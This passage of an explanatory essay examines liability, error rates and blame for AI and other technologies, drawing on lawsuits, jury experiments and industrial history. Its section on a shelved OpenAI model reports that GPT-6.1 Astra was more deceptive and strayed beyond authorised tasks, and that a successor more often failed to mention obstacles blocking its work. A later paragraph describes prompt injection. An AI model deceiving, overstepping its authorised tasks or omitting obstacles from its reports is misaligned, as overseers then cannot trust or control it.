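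In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced more suits, including one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father and other relatives were still pursuing claims in San Francisco on 1 December, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described them as learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

Other claims are in federal court. In April, a judge refused to pause a suit over the suicide of Stein-Erik Soelberg while a state court considers whether ChatGPT contributed to his killing of his mother (Daily Journal, 2026). In a Florida case about a mass shooting at a university, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

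Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida sued in June. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, their main allegation is that OpenAI made unfounded claims that its products were safe. The states also object to OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as generally "trustworthy and reliable". Because these cases compare the product with OpenAI's public claims about it, a low failure rate could help the company more than it would in a suit about one death.

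### One false sentence about a person

Warnings about errors helped OpenAI in a defamation case. In 2023, a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and the chatbot made up an accusation that Mark Walters, an American radio host, had embezzled money from a gun-rights group. The journalist soon found that this was false and never published it. Walters sued, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

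The judge gave several independent reasons. ChatGPT had told the journalist that it could not open the document, and OpenAI warned users about mistakes, so a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the accusation as fact. Walters had not shown negligence, because OpenAI had worked to reduce errors and warn of them, and he offered no evidence of what a more careful developer would have done. The judge rejected the idea that releasing a product known to make mistakes is negligent in itself, since that would amount to strict liability. OpenAI's knowledge that mistakes were possible also did not prove that it was reckless about this one. Walters admitted that he had suffered no losses.

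*Walters* is a ruling by one trial court on facts that strongly favoured OpenAI. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company suing Google, has a stronger claim of harm. It says customers cancelled contracts after Google's AI summaries falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta over false statements by its chatbot and settled in August 2025, then sued Google that October.

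When Senator Marsha Blackburn asked Google that autumn about false claims by its models, a Google executive told a Senate hearing that hallucinations were a known issue the company was working to reduce. Blackburn then found that Google's Gemma model had invented a sexual misconduct allegation against her, and wrote to the company that this was "not a harmless 'hallucination'" but defamation. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developers, saying it had never intended the model to answer consumers' factual questions.

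People can also complain under European data protection law, even if their reputation has not suffered. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and requires organisations to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data. In March 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Norway's regulator under these rules on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had told him that he was serving 21 years in prison for murdering two of his sons, and had mixed the story with true details such as his home town.

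On that view, one false statement is a breach, however rare such statements are. The rule requires "every reasonable step," so OpenAI has some room to argue that it did what it could. But a task force of European data protection authorities had already concluded in 2024 that warning users about unreliable output is not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle. The kind of warning that helped defeat Walters's claim in Georgia might therefore do little for OpenAI in Norway.

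German courts can also act on a single false statement. In September 2025, a Hamburg court issued an interim order requiring Elon Musk's company xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false claim that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. Campact did not have to show how often Grok was wrong about others.

### A model that OpenAI did not release

Developers sometimes decide not to release a product because of their own test results. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it, Reuters reported on 28 September. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. Only weeks earlier, its predecessor had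 scored 0% on OpenAI's test of overstepping, so a good result for one version is weak evidence about the next.

The public knows which kinds of failure in GPT-6.1 Astra worried OpenAI, but not the model's scores or the pass mark. OpenAI had written of "a very high standard for alignment" for models with advanced hacking abilities, but gave no number. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the model narrowly missed a fixed limit or performed so badly that no limit was needed.

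When OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it reported that the model scored about the same as its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests, but that in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. This is slight evidence that OpenAI does not require every new model to match the old one on every measure.

In March 2026, OpenAI indefinitely postponed an erotic version of ChatGPT, partly because its age checks had "unacceptable error rates", according to The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026). Advisers had also warned about users' mental health, and the company wanted to concentrate on other products. Because OpenAI had several reasons for the postponement, it is hard to tell whether a lower error rate would have saved the feature.

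## Does disclosing an error rate reduce or increase blame?

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without publishing its test scores. A company that measures how often its product fails has to consider how a jury would view the figure if the product later hurt someone. If juries punish companies for knowing their error rates, companies have the same reason as armies not to measure them, and they will be less likely to find faults they could have fixed.

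In *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, the economist Kip Viscusi (2015) suspects that car makers stopped writing analyses that weigh the cost of a recall against the lives at risk after juries punished them for it, though he says the causal link is not known. General Motors may be an example. In 2014 it began recalling cars whose ignition switches could slip out of position on the road, cutting the power and sometimes disabling the airbags. It linked 13 deaths to the fault. Viscusi found no sign that GM had done such an analysis, and a company memo had told staff to keep words such as "defect", "safety" and "serious" out of their reports. Researchers have tested part of Viscusi's argument by asking members of the public to judge invented lawsuits.

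### The radiologist who overruled the AI

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues ran the main experiment on AI error rates, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They gave 652 American adults a case in which a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and 682 others a case in which he had missed a cancer. Each participant read one of five versions of the case and, acting as a juror, decided whether the radiologist had met the standard of care. The results for the brain bleed were as follows.

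| What the mock jurors read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50.0% |
| AI also missed it, and its false omission rate is 1% | about a third |
| AI caught the bleed | 72.9% |
| AI caught it, and its false discovery rate is 50% | about half |

The radiologist benefited little, if at all, when the AI system also missed the bleed, since the gap between 56% and 50% could be chance. He fared much worse when the system caught it, unless the jurors knew how often it raised false alarms. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein explains this by saying that people tend to assume AI "gets everything perfect", and that once they learn otherwise, they sympathise more with a doctor who contradicted it. Participants in the cancer case also judged the radiologist more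 harshly when AI had found the disease, but the error rates made less difference there.

The 1% figure helped the defence because it is reasonable to agree with a tool that is right about 99 of every 100 scans it clears. The 50% figure helped because a tool is easier to doubt when half its alerts are wrong. One tool can have both rates. For example, out of 1,000 scans, it might flag 100, of which 50 show a bleed, and clear 900, of which nine show one. A defence lawyer could stress how reliable the tool is in one trial and how unreliable it is in the next.

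The jurors may have been too lenient about the ignored alert. Only 59 of the 1,000 patients in this example have a bleed, but 50 of the 100 patients the tool flags do. An alert therefore means an even chance of a bleed, which is a strong reason to look at the scan again.

In an experiment published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, Bernstein's team tested whether people blame a radiologist less if he reads a scan twice. In the scenario, the AI correctly flagged a brain scan, but the radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. The radiologist read the scan either once, after seeing the AI's result, or twice, before and after seeing it. According to the preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 participants (75%) found against him after a single reading and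 74 of 140 (53%) after two.

The radiologist missed the same bleed both times, so the participants were responding to how carefully he had worked. The researchers gave them no error rate, yet the share who sided against him fell by about as much as it had when jurors learned of the 50% false discovery rate. The double reading included both an independent first opinion and a second look, so it isn't clear which mattered. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warns in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that the penalty for wrongly overruling AI pushes radiologists to go along with it, which leads to unnecessary follow-up tests.

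Other experiments have found a similar penalty outside radiology. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to rate, from 1 (unreasonable) to 7, the decision of a doctor whose chemotherapy dose harmed a cancer patient. A doctor who accepted the AI's advice to give the standard dose scored 5.77, and one who rejected it scored 3.87. But the second doctor had also departed from standard care, which could account for much of the gap. In the fairer comparison, where the AI recommended an unusual dose, doctors who rejected the advice and gave the standard dose scored 4.55, slightly below the 5.09 for those who accepted it, so following standard practice didn't protect them.

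Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated this experiment with American adults, German adults and 248 German doctors. The doctors' views matter because German courts rely heavily on judge-appointed medical experts. All three groups thought it less reasonable to reject standard advice than to accept it, but saw little difference when the advice was unusual. Among Americans, the gap for standard advice was 0.7 points, down from 1.9 in the earlier experiment. Neither team told participants how often the AI was wrong, so these experiments can't show whether disclosing an error rate would have removed the penalty.

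### The car maker that put a price on lives

Lawyers had long before used a company's own figures against it. In 1972 another car hit a Ford Pinto from behind, and the fire killed the driver and badly injured her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. A jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. In a study, Ford estimated that a safer fuel system would cost $11 a vehicle, or $137.5 million in all, and bring benefits of $49.6 million, counting each death by burning as $200,000. The study was about fires in rollovers, not rear collisions, but Viscusi writes that lawyers used it in court to portray Ford as callous.

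General Motors had a similar memo from 1973, in which an engineer calculated that preventing fuel fires was worth $2.20 per new car. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered the company to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages to six people who were severely burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. The plaintiffs said that moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59 a car, and one juror told reporters that to GM people were "just like numbers". A judge later cut the damages to about $1.1 billion.

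Both companies did their cost-benefit analyses badly, so these verdicts don't prove that juries dislike such analysis in itself. The companies valued a life at roughly what courts awarded for a death, and those awards mainly replace lost income. Economists instead ask how much people will pay to avoid a small risk of dying, which around 1999 gave a value of about $7 million a life. Using that figure, Viscusi puts the benefit of moving GM's fuel tank at $77 a car, nine times the cost, so the jury had reason to think the design was wrong even by an economist's test.

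Viscusi, in *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), tested whether a better analysis would have protected the company. He gave 489 people eligible for jury service a case about a car maker that could have prevented ten expected deaths by changing an electrical system, at a cost of $40 million, or $400 a car. The victims' families had already won $800,000 in compensation, and participants decided whether to add punitive damages. The last two rows of the table come from his follow-up study of 206 people, *Punitive Damages* (2002).

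| What the company had done | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis of costs and lives | 85% | $1 million |
| An analysis valuing a life at $800,000 | about the same | $3.5 million |
| An analysis valuing a life at $3 million, as the US road safety regulator did | no lower | $10 million |
| An engineer's analysis that played no part in the decision | 89% | $3 million |
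| An analysis, with an explanation of how such studies had improved its cars | 76% | $1 million |

Ten lives at $3 million each come to $30 million, less than the $40 million fix. The company would not have been negligent under the Hand formula, yet it faced the largest award. Viscusi guesses that its $3 million figure gave jurors a figure to exceed, because they wanted to make the company value safety more than it already did. A good average safety record didn't help much either, since 85% of participants wanted to punish the company that did no analysis, even though it had one of the best records for cars of its type.

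The bottom row is more encouraging for a company that measures its risks. Jurors in this group learned that similar studies had led to stronger doors and other improvements, and that the company had spent its money on changes that might save more lives at less cost. With about 100 people in each group, the fall from 85% to 76% could be due to chance, but the median award returned to the level for a company that had never analyzed the risk. How a company explains its analysis may therefore matter as much as whether it did one.

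### Is it bias to punish a calculation?

Viscusi thinks hindsight led the jurors into a mistake. Because they knew someone had died, he argues, they compared a life with a cheap part and forgot the many cars in which the part would have made no difference. The psychologist Robert MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, accepts the figures but doubts that they show hindsight bias, which means overestimating how likely an event had seemed beforehand. Everyone in the experiment knew about the deaths, and Viscusi had no evidence that people who read about an analysis thought the accident had been more likely. They may have believed that trading lives for money is wrong, which would be a disagreement about values that teaching them probability wouldn't settle.

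Lempert (1999), in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, had criticised an earlier experiment in which Viscusi and the psychologist Reid Hastie asked people whether a railway was reckless to keep running trains over a track that safety officials considered dangerous. Only some participants were told that an accident had followed. Lempert noted that the participants never deliberated, that law reviews seldom send such work to other scientists for review, and that Exxon, which was then fighting $5 billion in punitive damages over the *Exxon Valdez* spill, had helped pay for the research. He didn't think the funding was enough reason to dismiss the findings. His better objection is that an accident is evidence about risk, so someone who thought a derailment almost impossible ought to think it more likely after one has happened.

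Lempert also argued that punitive damages exist mainly to punish immoral conduct, so a jury that ignores the economics is not necessarily doing its job badly. His argument also applies to the car experiment, though he wrote before it. But a company deciding whether to measure its risks will care more about the size of the award than about whether the jurors were biased or principled. The critics' arguments matter more to whether the law should change than to what a company's lawyers will advise in the meantime.

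### Whose error rate is it?

Numbers helped Bernstein's radiologist and hurt Viscusi's car maker, probably mainly because the car maker had designed its product, while the radiologist had not built the AI. The car maker's analysis showed that it had accepted some deaths to save money, whereas the AI's error rate helped to show how hard the radiologist's decision had been.

Disclosing the invented benefits program's error rate could either reduce or increase blame. Suppose an official distrusts a flag, keeps paying the claimant, and later learns that the claim was fraudulent. The program's 91% false discovery rate would be a good excuse for him. The same rate would be damning for an agency that stopped the cleaner's money because of a flag alone. Similarly, a 50% false discovery rate might protect a hospital's radiologist but raise the question of why the hospital bought the software.

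The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because the experiments also differ in other ways. Bernstein's defendant was an individual, while Viscusi's was a corporation. Bernstein's jurors gave a yes or no answer about fault, while Viscusi's chose a sum of money as punishment. Viscusi also told every participant how many deaths to expect, so he varied the company's reasoning, not whether it disclosed a rate. A direct test would keep Bernstein's brain scan and error rates but put the hospital or the software company on trial.

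### The same mistake by a person and a machine

A company may also face more blame for a machine's mistake than a person would for an identical one. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2022), 967 American trial judges assessed a road accident caused by either a self-driving car or a human driver. The judges assigned more fault to the self-driving car and awarded higher damages for the same injury. On the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Rachlinski and Wistrich partly defend assigning more fault to the car, since engineers who planned badly may deserve more blame than a driver whose attention wandered, but they see no similar justification for treating the same injury as more serious.

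Members of the public react in much the same way. In the experiment reported in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 people read six stories about crashes and blamed machine drivers more than human ones, whether the driving was easy or hard. In *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, a Swedish interview study, women were much more willing to forgive a radiologist than an AI system for missing a cancer, because they saw making mistakes as human. Two also worried that a faulty AI system would repeat its error across many patients.

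Studies conflict on whom people blame when a person and a machine share control. The Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* reports a study in which people mostly blamed the automation and its manufacturer for a crash. But *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) found that people blame even drivers who could not reasonably have taken over from the failing system in time to avoid the crash. In an experiment outside driving, the 50 participants in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) gave an AI system an average blame score of 78 and its human user 45.

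All of this concerns equal mistakes, not equal error rates. People who blame a driverless car more may be assuming that it ought to crash less often than they do. If so, publishing a very low crash rate could raise expectations and make each remaining crash look worse. Marchant (2020) makes the related argument that lawyers may be able to say after almost any crash that a self-driving car should have detected and avoided the danger, so manufacturers could pay more in total even as accidents decline.

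A South Korean experiment, listed in a public trial registry as *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability* (2025), could help to settle this. The researchers had 6,200 people judge traffic accidents, and described some of the self-driving cars as better than human drivers at predicting and avoiding accidents and others as equally good. They finished in March 2026, but their registry entry, updated at the end of that month, contains no results.

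### From mock jurors to real ones

Most people in these experiments read a short story on their own and then answered questions. They heard no witnesses, and no one had to pay the damages they chose. Many also read carelessly. Tobia and colleagues excluded 693 of the 2,060 people who finished their survey for failing comprehension checks, and Tacconelli and colleagues kept only 1,202 of 2,291 Americans. A real jury might include people like those the researchers excluded. The stories also begin with an injury and a lawsuit, but most malpractice claims settle before a jury hears them.

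Discussion among jurors could change the results in either direction. MacCoun cites evidence that groups are somewhat less prone to hindsight bias than individuals. But in a study of about 500 mock juries that Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman published in 2000, juries usually settled on higher punitive awards than their typical member had favoured before deliberating.

Juries have reached different verdicts about Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes but needs a driver's constant supervision. In 2023 a California jury awarded nothing to Justine Hsu, who had sued Tesla over a crash. Jurors told Roy, Levine and Jin of Reuters that driver distraction was to blame and that Tesla had clearly warned that the car did not drive itself. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a crash that killed a woman and injured her boyfriend, and its award included $200 million in punitive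 damages. The driver admitted that his phone had distracted him, but testified that he had "trusted the technology too much", according to Axios' *Tesla Autopilot verdict sends a chill across the industry* (2025).

The Florida plaintiffs argued that Tesla had misled customers about what Autopilot could do. These two verdicts fit the idea that companies are blamed less when they are candid about a system's limits and more when they oversell it. But a warning to stay alert doesn't disclose an error rate, and the Florida victims, who were standing outside the car, had never agreed to rely on Autopilot.

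## Does tolerating a stated error rate make systems safer?

However jurors react to a published error rate, an operator that commits itself to one may make fewer errors. To know whether it is within its limit, it has to count its mistakes, which the invented benefits agency never did. It can then use the count to compare the program with the officials who used to do the job and to see where repairs would do the most good. Suppose one fault in the program causes 400 wrong flags a year, another causes five, and each would cost $50,000 to repair. From the count, the agency can see that repairing the first fault would protect 80 times as many people for the same money, even if a newspaper story about one of the five wrong flags tempts it to repair the second fault first.

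Some developers argue that accepting more errors now will mean fewer later because the system learns from them. Insurance Thought Leadership's *The Underlying Question for Insurance AI* illustrates this with self-driving cars. Tesla put its driver-assistance software on the road quickly to collect data, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, has said that problems are inevitable but that the approach will reduce deaths in the long run. Google's Waymo moved more slowly and used more expensive sensors. By the article's count, Waymo's robotaxis have driven 200 million paid miles unsupervised, and Tesla's have driven 380,000 without a safety driver. These figures are poor support for the argument so far, though distance isn't a measure of safety, and the companies differ in their equipment as well as in how quickly they deployed it.

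### How a batch passes inspection

Armies tolerated stated error rates long before AI. Until the Second World War, US government inspectors examined every item the government bought and sent back the faulty ones. This was slow, and impossible for munitions when the test destroyed them. Quality Magazine traces the army's sampling tables of 1942 and 1943 to this problem. *New DoD Quality Assurance Practices* (Richter and Lorber, 1994), a study for the Pentagon, reports that sampling improved the quality of what the military received and let it employ far fewer inspectors.

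The tables relied on an acceptable quality level, or AQL, which is the average fault rate a buyer will tolerate from a supplier. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan* explains that the two sides agree on the AQL, then use the batch size to look up how many items to test and how many faults to allow. For a batch of 2,000 detonators and an AQL of 1%, the usual plan is to test 125 and accept the batch if three or fewer fail. The chance of acceptance depends on how many of the 2,000 are faulty.

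| Faulty detonators in the batch | Chance that the buyer accepts it |
|---|---|
| 20 (1%) | 97% |
| 60 (3%) | 48% |
| 100 (5%) | 12% |

A supplier whose fault rate stays within the agreed level rarely has a batch rejected, while one whose rate is well above it soon has several rejected. If two out of five successive batches fail, the buyer switches to a stricter plan that allows only two faults in a sample of 125. The army's tables also set tougher limits for serious faults than for minor ones.

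The benefits agency could have used the same method. If it had decided that no more than 1% of the people whose payments it stopped should be innocent, and had checked 125 flags in the first week, it would have found that about 114 were wrong. But an army that sets its AQL too high has to fight with the duds itself, whereas claimants would suffer the errors the agency allowed.

### When suppliers aim for the limit

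A supplier that already meets the AQL has little reason to do better. According to Richter and Lorber, plans that allowed three faults led manufacturers to believe the Pentagon would accept less than it had ordered, and gave Congress and the public the impression that it would willingly pay for defective goods. Japanese companies were achieving higher quality with less waste by controlling production instead of inspecting finished goods. In October 1986 the Pentagon began telling its staff to remove AQLs from military specifications, and it eventually permitted only plans that reject a batch if the sample contains any fault. Later civilian standards kept the initials but changed their meaning to "acceptance quality limit", according to ASTM's *Preservation of the military standards for acceptance sampling*.

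After the Pentagon's ban, contractors and inspectors had no guidance on how to use the new plans, so they went back to checking every item, at great cost. A plan that allows no faults can be less strict than one that allows some. If the buyer tests only 13 detonators and accepts the batch when all 13 work, a batch with 5% faulty will pass about half the time. Under the plan that allows three faults in 125, the same batch would pass only 12% of the time. Richter and Lorber recommended keeping the old sampling plans for simple products with a good record, and controlling the manufacturing process for the most critical features of other products.

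### A good average for two groups

An operator with a limit to meet may also choose a denominator that makes its error rate look low. Meta could describe the same mistakes as one in ten removals or as fewer than one in 1,000 posts, so a 1% limit would be strict if it applied to removals but almost meaningless if it applied to all posts. Similarly, the credit bureaus' trade association found reassurance in the study that alarmed the FTC.

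Even with a sensible denominator, an average error rate can hide a group with a higher rate. Suppose the benefits agency promises to flag no more than 1% of honest claimants. Of 100,000 honest claimants, 10,000 have more than one employer, and the program sometimes counts their wages twice. The agency then updates the program.

| | Honest claimants | Wrongly flagged before the update | Wrongly flagged after it |
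|---|---|---|---|
| One employer | 90,000 | 450 (0.5%) | 180 (0.2%) |
| More than one employer | 10,000 | 550 (5.5%) | 800 (8%) |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,000 (1%) | 980 (0.98%) |

The agency keeps its promise before and after the update and can announce an improvement, but the update has made things worse for people with several jobs. They used to be 11 times as likely as other claimants to be wrongly flagged, and now they are 40 times as likely.

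The obvious remedy is a separate limit for each group, but that can increase the total number of wrong flags. Suppose the only program with equal error rates wrongly flags 1.5% of each group. It would wrongly flag 150 people with several jobs instead of 800, but 1,350 other people instead of 180, an overall increase of 520. Someone has to decide whether equal treatment justifies that increase.

Bambauer and Zarsky (2025), in *Fair-Enough AI*, complain that regulators avoid such decisions. They imagine a court system choosing a tool to predict which defendants would be dangerous if released before trial. One tool is fairly accurate but overstates the risk more often for Black and male defendants. Another has no such bias but makes slightly more errors. A third is accurate and unbiased but uses more sensitive personal data. Bambauer and Zarsky find no official framework for choosing among them.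 The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires accuracy, privacy and protection against bias without setting minimum levels or ranking them. Officials can then criticise a developer for whichever goal it gave up.

Under one proposal, where the law sets no priorities, a tool would count as "fair enough" if its developer had weighed the trade-offs carefully. This would give developers more certainty without excusing tools that are needlessly inaccurate or biased. But developers would still decide how many errors other people have to bear. Legislatures and regulators have a better claim to set the limit because they answer to the public.

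### Getting used to warning signs

People can also relax a limit without noticing. On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, which rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2015) described how people in an organisation gradually come to accept departures from its own standards as normal, a process she called the normalization of deviance.

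Engineers responded to the seal damage by adding a heat-resistant putty, and because the shuttle kept returning safely, NASA came to see the seals as an acceptable risk, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Each review compared the latest damage with what the previous review had accepted, so the standard slipped gradually. Vaughan's later paper *System Effects* adds that many parts of the shuttle behaved unexpectedly on every mission, which made a worn seal look less alarming than it does in hindsight. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 after getting used to pieces of foam breaking off during launch.

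Measuring more carefully might have saved Challenger. The presidential commission that investigated the accident counted damaged seals on seven of 24 earlier flights, or 29%. When it sorted the flights by joint temperature, it found damage on three of the 20 warmer flights and all four colder ones. Challenger took off in near-freezing weather. Engineers had warned about the cold the night before, but the discussion covered only flights that had shown damage, so nobody saw how sharply the damage rate depended on temperature.

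The same habit may be forming in AI security. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison (2025) recommended an essay by Johann Rehberger that applies Vaughan's idea to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email to take control of an AI system that reads them. Willison feared that people would not care about the weakness until it caused serious and well-publicised losses. A long run without losses is weak evidence of safety here, because attackers may not have tried yet. A stated limit on errors offers some protection against this habit, as long as the operator sets it before seeing the results and does not keep raising it.

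### Infections that hospitals had accepted

The most relevant evidence on what happens when people stop accepting an error rate comes from hospitals, not AI. Many intensive care patients have a catheter, a thin tube, in a large vein near the heart, and bacteria can travel along it into the blood. In the early 2000s, American intensive care units had an estimated 80,000 such infections a year, which may have caused up to 28,000 deaths. Many staff regarded the infections as inevitable.

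*An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) describes a programme based on the premise that these infections were preventable. Its organisers invited every Michigan hospital with an adult intensive care unit to join, and 103 units, with 85% of the state's intensive care beds, supplied data. Staff were to wash their hands, use full sterile barriers, clean the patient's skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine, avoid inserting catheters in the groin if possible, and remove catheters that a patient no longer needed. A checklist covered these steps, and staff could stop a doctor who skipped one, except in an emergency. Each unit regularly received its own infection figures.

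The mean rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days (days on which a patient has a catheter) to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. After adjusting for differences between hospitals, the researchers estimated a 66% reduction. The median fell from 2.7 to zero within three months, but that doesn't mean infections had stopped, because a typical unit had only about 500 catheter-days in three months. At 1.4 infections per 1,000, about half of such units would have none by luck.

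Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues, who included two of the programme's leaders, attribute part of its success to a change in how staff saw infections. At workshops, the organisers told the story of Josie King, an 18-month-old who died after a series of hospital errors that began with a catheter infection. They also showed how much infection rates varied between units, which made it harder to argue that nothing could be done. Units could compare their rates with other units', but the programme did not publish the figures. The organisers made heavy use of error rates but refused to treat any particular rate as normal, and they relied on peer pressure more than punishment.

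The Michigan study could not prove that the programme caused the fall. It had no comparison group, and units decided when to start. Forty-eight of the 103 units supplied no figures from before the programme, although the results were similar among the 53 that reported continuously. Nobody checked whether staff followed the five procedures, and the units were introducing other safety measures at the same time.

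A later trial gives better evidence of cause. Marsteller, Sexton and colleagues (2012), in *A multicenter, phased, cluster-randomized controlled trial to reduce central line-associated bloodstream infections*, randomly assigned 35 hospitals to begin a similar programme in March or October 2007. By the last three months of that year, the rate had fallen from 4.48 to 1.33 in the first group and from 2.71 to 2.16 in the second, which was just starting. The first group had more room to improve because its initial rate was higher, but the second group's rate also dropped below 1 within a year of starting.

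The results of England's version, Matching Michigan, were less convincing. Infection rates in adult units fell from 3.7 to 1.48 over 20 months. But units waiting to join improved just as quickly as those taking part, and infections that patients had acquired before reaching intensive care also fell. For *Explaining Matching Michigan* (2013), Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues visited 17 participating units and found that one had transformed its practices, five had stepped up existing efforts and 11 had changed little. The government had been pressing English hospitals to cut infections for years, and some staff saw the programme as another order from above. Units also differed in how they identified and counted infections, so changes in counting may explain some of the recorded fall.

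These studies tested a package of measures, so they can't show how much the change in attitude contributed. To find out, researchers would have to give two groups of units the same procedures and persuade only one group that infections were preventable. Hospitals also had five cheap procedures that they knew would prevent catheter infections, while developers may have no remedy for some AI errors. Operators could still compare their error rates, as the Michigan units did with infections, and an operator with ten times as many errors as another on similar cases would struggle to call them unavoidable.

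### Paying everyone who is hurt

A limit on errors does not help the people hurt within it, such as the cleaner who must find two months' rent or someone wrongly marked within Lavender's 10% error rate. But a society can accept a rate of harm and still pay each victim, as the United States does with vaccines. Even a properly made vaccine seriously injures a very small number of people while protecting many others. In the early 1980s, lawsuits led several manufacturers to stop making vaccines, and in 1986 Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program.

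An injured person claims against the government and does not have to show that anyone was careless or that the vaccine was defective. An official table lists recognised injuries and how soon after vaccination they must begin. If someone has a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a tetanus vaccine, for example, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. People whose injuries are not in the table have to prove that the vaccine caused them. A tax on each dose, 75 cents for every disease the vaccine prevents, pays for the awards. These had passed $5 billion by 2025.

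In return, manufacturers gained protection from lawsuits. People generally have to go through the programme before they can sue, and the Supreme Court held in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that the 1986 act bars claims that a vaccine's design was defective.

Several scholars have proposed similar arrangements for AI. The law professor Tracy Hresko Pearl recommended a compensation fund for victims of self-driving car crashes. In 2021, Søren Holm, Catherine Stanton and Benjamin Bartlett argued that AI strengthens the case for no-fault compensation in health care, where patients may not be able to find out who or what was to blame. Such a fund would be easiest to run for harms as recognisable as those in the vaccine table. For example, the benefits agency's records would show whose payments it had wrongly stopped. It is much harder to tell whether AI caused a late cancer diagnosis, so patients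 might still face a long dispute.

The main weakness of these schemes is that payment without fault may not change anyone's conduct. A vaccine maker's products carry the same tax per dose however many injuries they cause, so pressure to improve has to come from regulators or customers. Suppose a fund paid $1,000 to each of the 9,990 honest claimants whom the benefits program flags, or almost $10 million a year. If general taxes funded the payments, the agency would have no financial reason to spend $165,000 on having officials check the flags first. If the money came from the agency's own budget, the checks would cost it far less than the payments they prevented.

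Evidence from road accidents is mixed. In the 1970s, several American states adopted no-fault car insurance, under which injured drivers claim from their own insurers and are less able to sue. Some studies found that fatal accidents became more common as a result, while others found no effect.

Some no-fault schemes are designed to give whoever could prevent the harm a financial reason to do so. Workers' compensation pays injured employees without proof of fault, but it usually charges larger employers more if their workers make more claims. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer generally has to pay people injured by an insured car that was driving itself. It can then recover the money from anyone else who was legally responsible, such as the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to prove that the car was defective, but the insurer may have to in order to recover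 the money.

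## Does liability for each failure make systems safer?

The economic case for making someone pay for every failure is that whoever pays has a reason to prevent the next one. A regulator can require only the precautions it has thought of, but a company that pays for each injury gains from any precaution that costs less than the injuries it prevents. If the benefits agency had to compensate every claimant whose money it wrongly stopped, it could have officials check the flags, repair the fault with second jobs or write to claimants before cutting them off, and it would have a reason to find out which worked best.

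Supporters of this argument often point to anaesthesia. In the early 1980s, American anaesthetists paid some of the highest malpractice premiums in medicine. Their professional society began studying insurers' files on closed claims and found that many of the worst injuries happened because patients did not get enough oxygen. The society adopted monitoring standards in 1986, and blood-oxygen monitors soon became routine. Deaths and premiums fell. Monitors were improving anyway, so it is hard to say how much the lawsuits contributed.

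### Finding out, proving it and suing

Liability gives a company this incentive only if injured people make it pay. They have to find out that they were harmed, prove what caused it and be able to afford a lawsuit. Roughly,

expected payment = total harm × share of victims who sue × share of those who win compensation.

The law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom noted in 2015 on the legal website Jotwell that only about 2% of American patients injured by medical negligence sue, and that one in six well-founded claims receives nothing. Suppose the same were true of the 9,990 honest claimants whom the benefits program flags, and that each lost $1,000. Their losses would come to almost $10 million, but the agency would pay only about 167 of them, a total of $167,000. Having officials check every flag would cost about $165,000. The agency would have almost no financial reason to do it, even though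 the checks would prevent losses about 60 times their cost.

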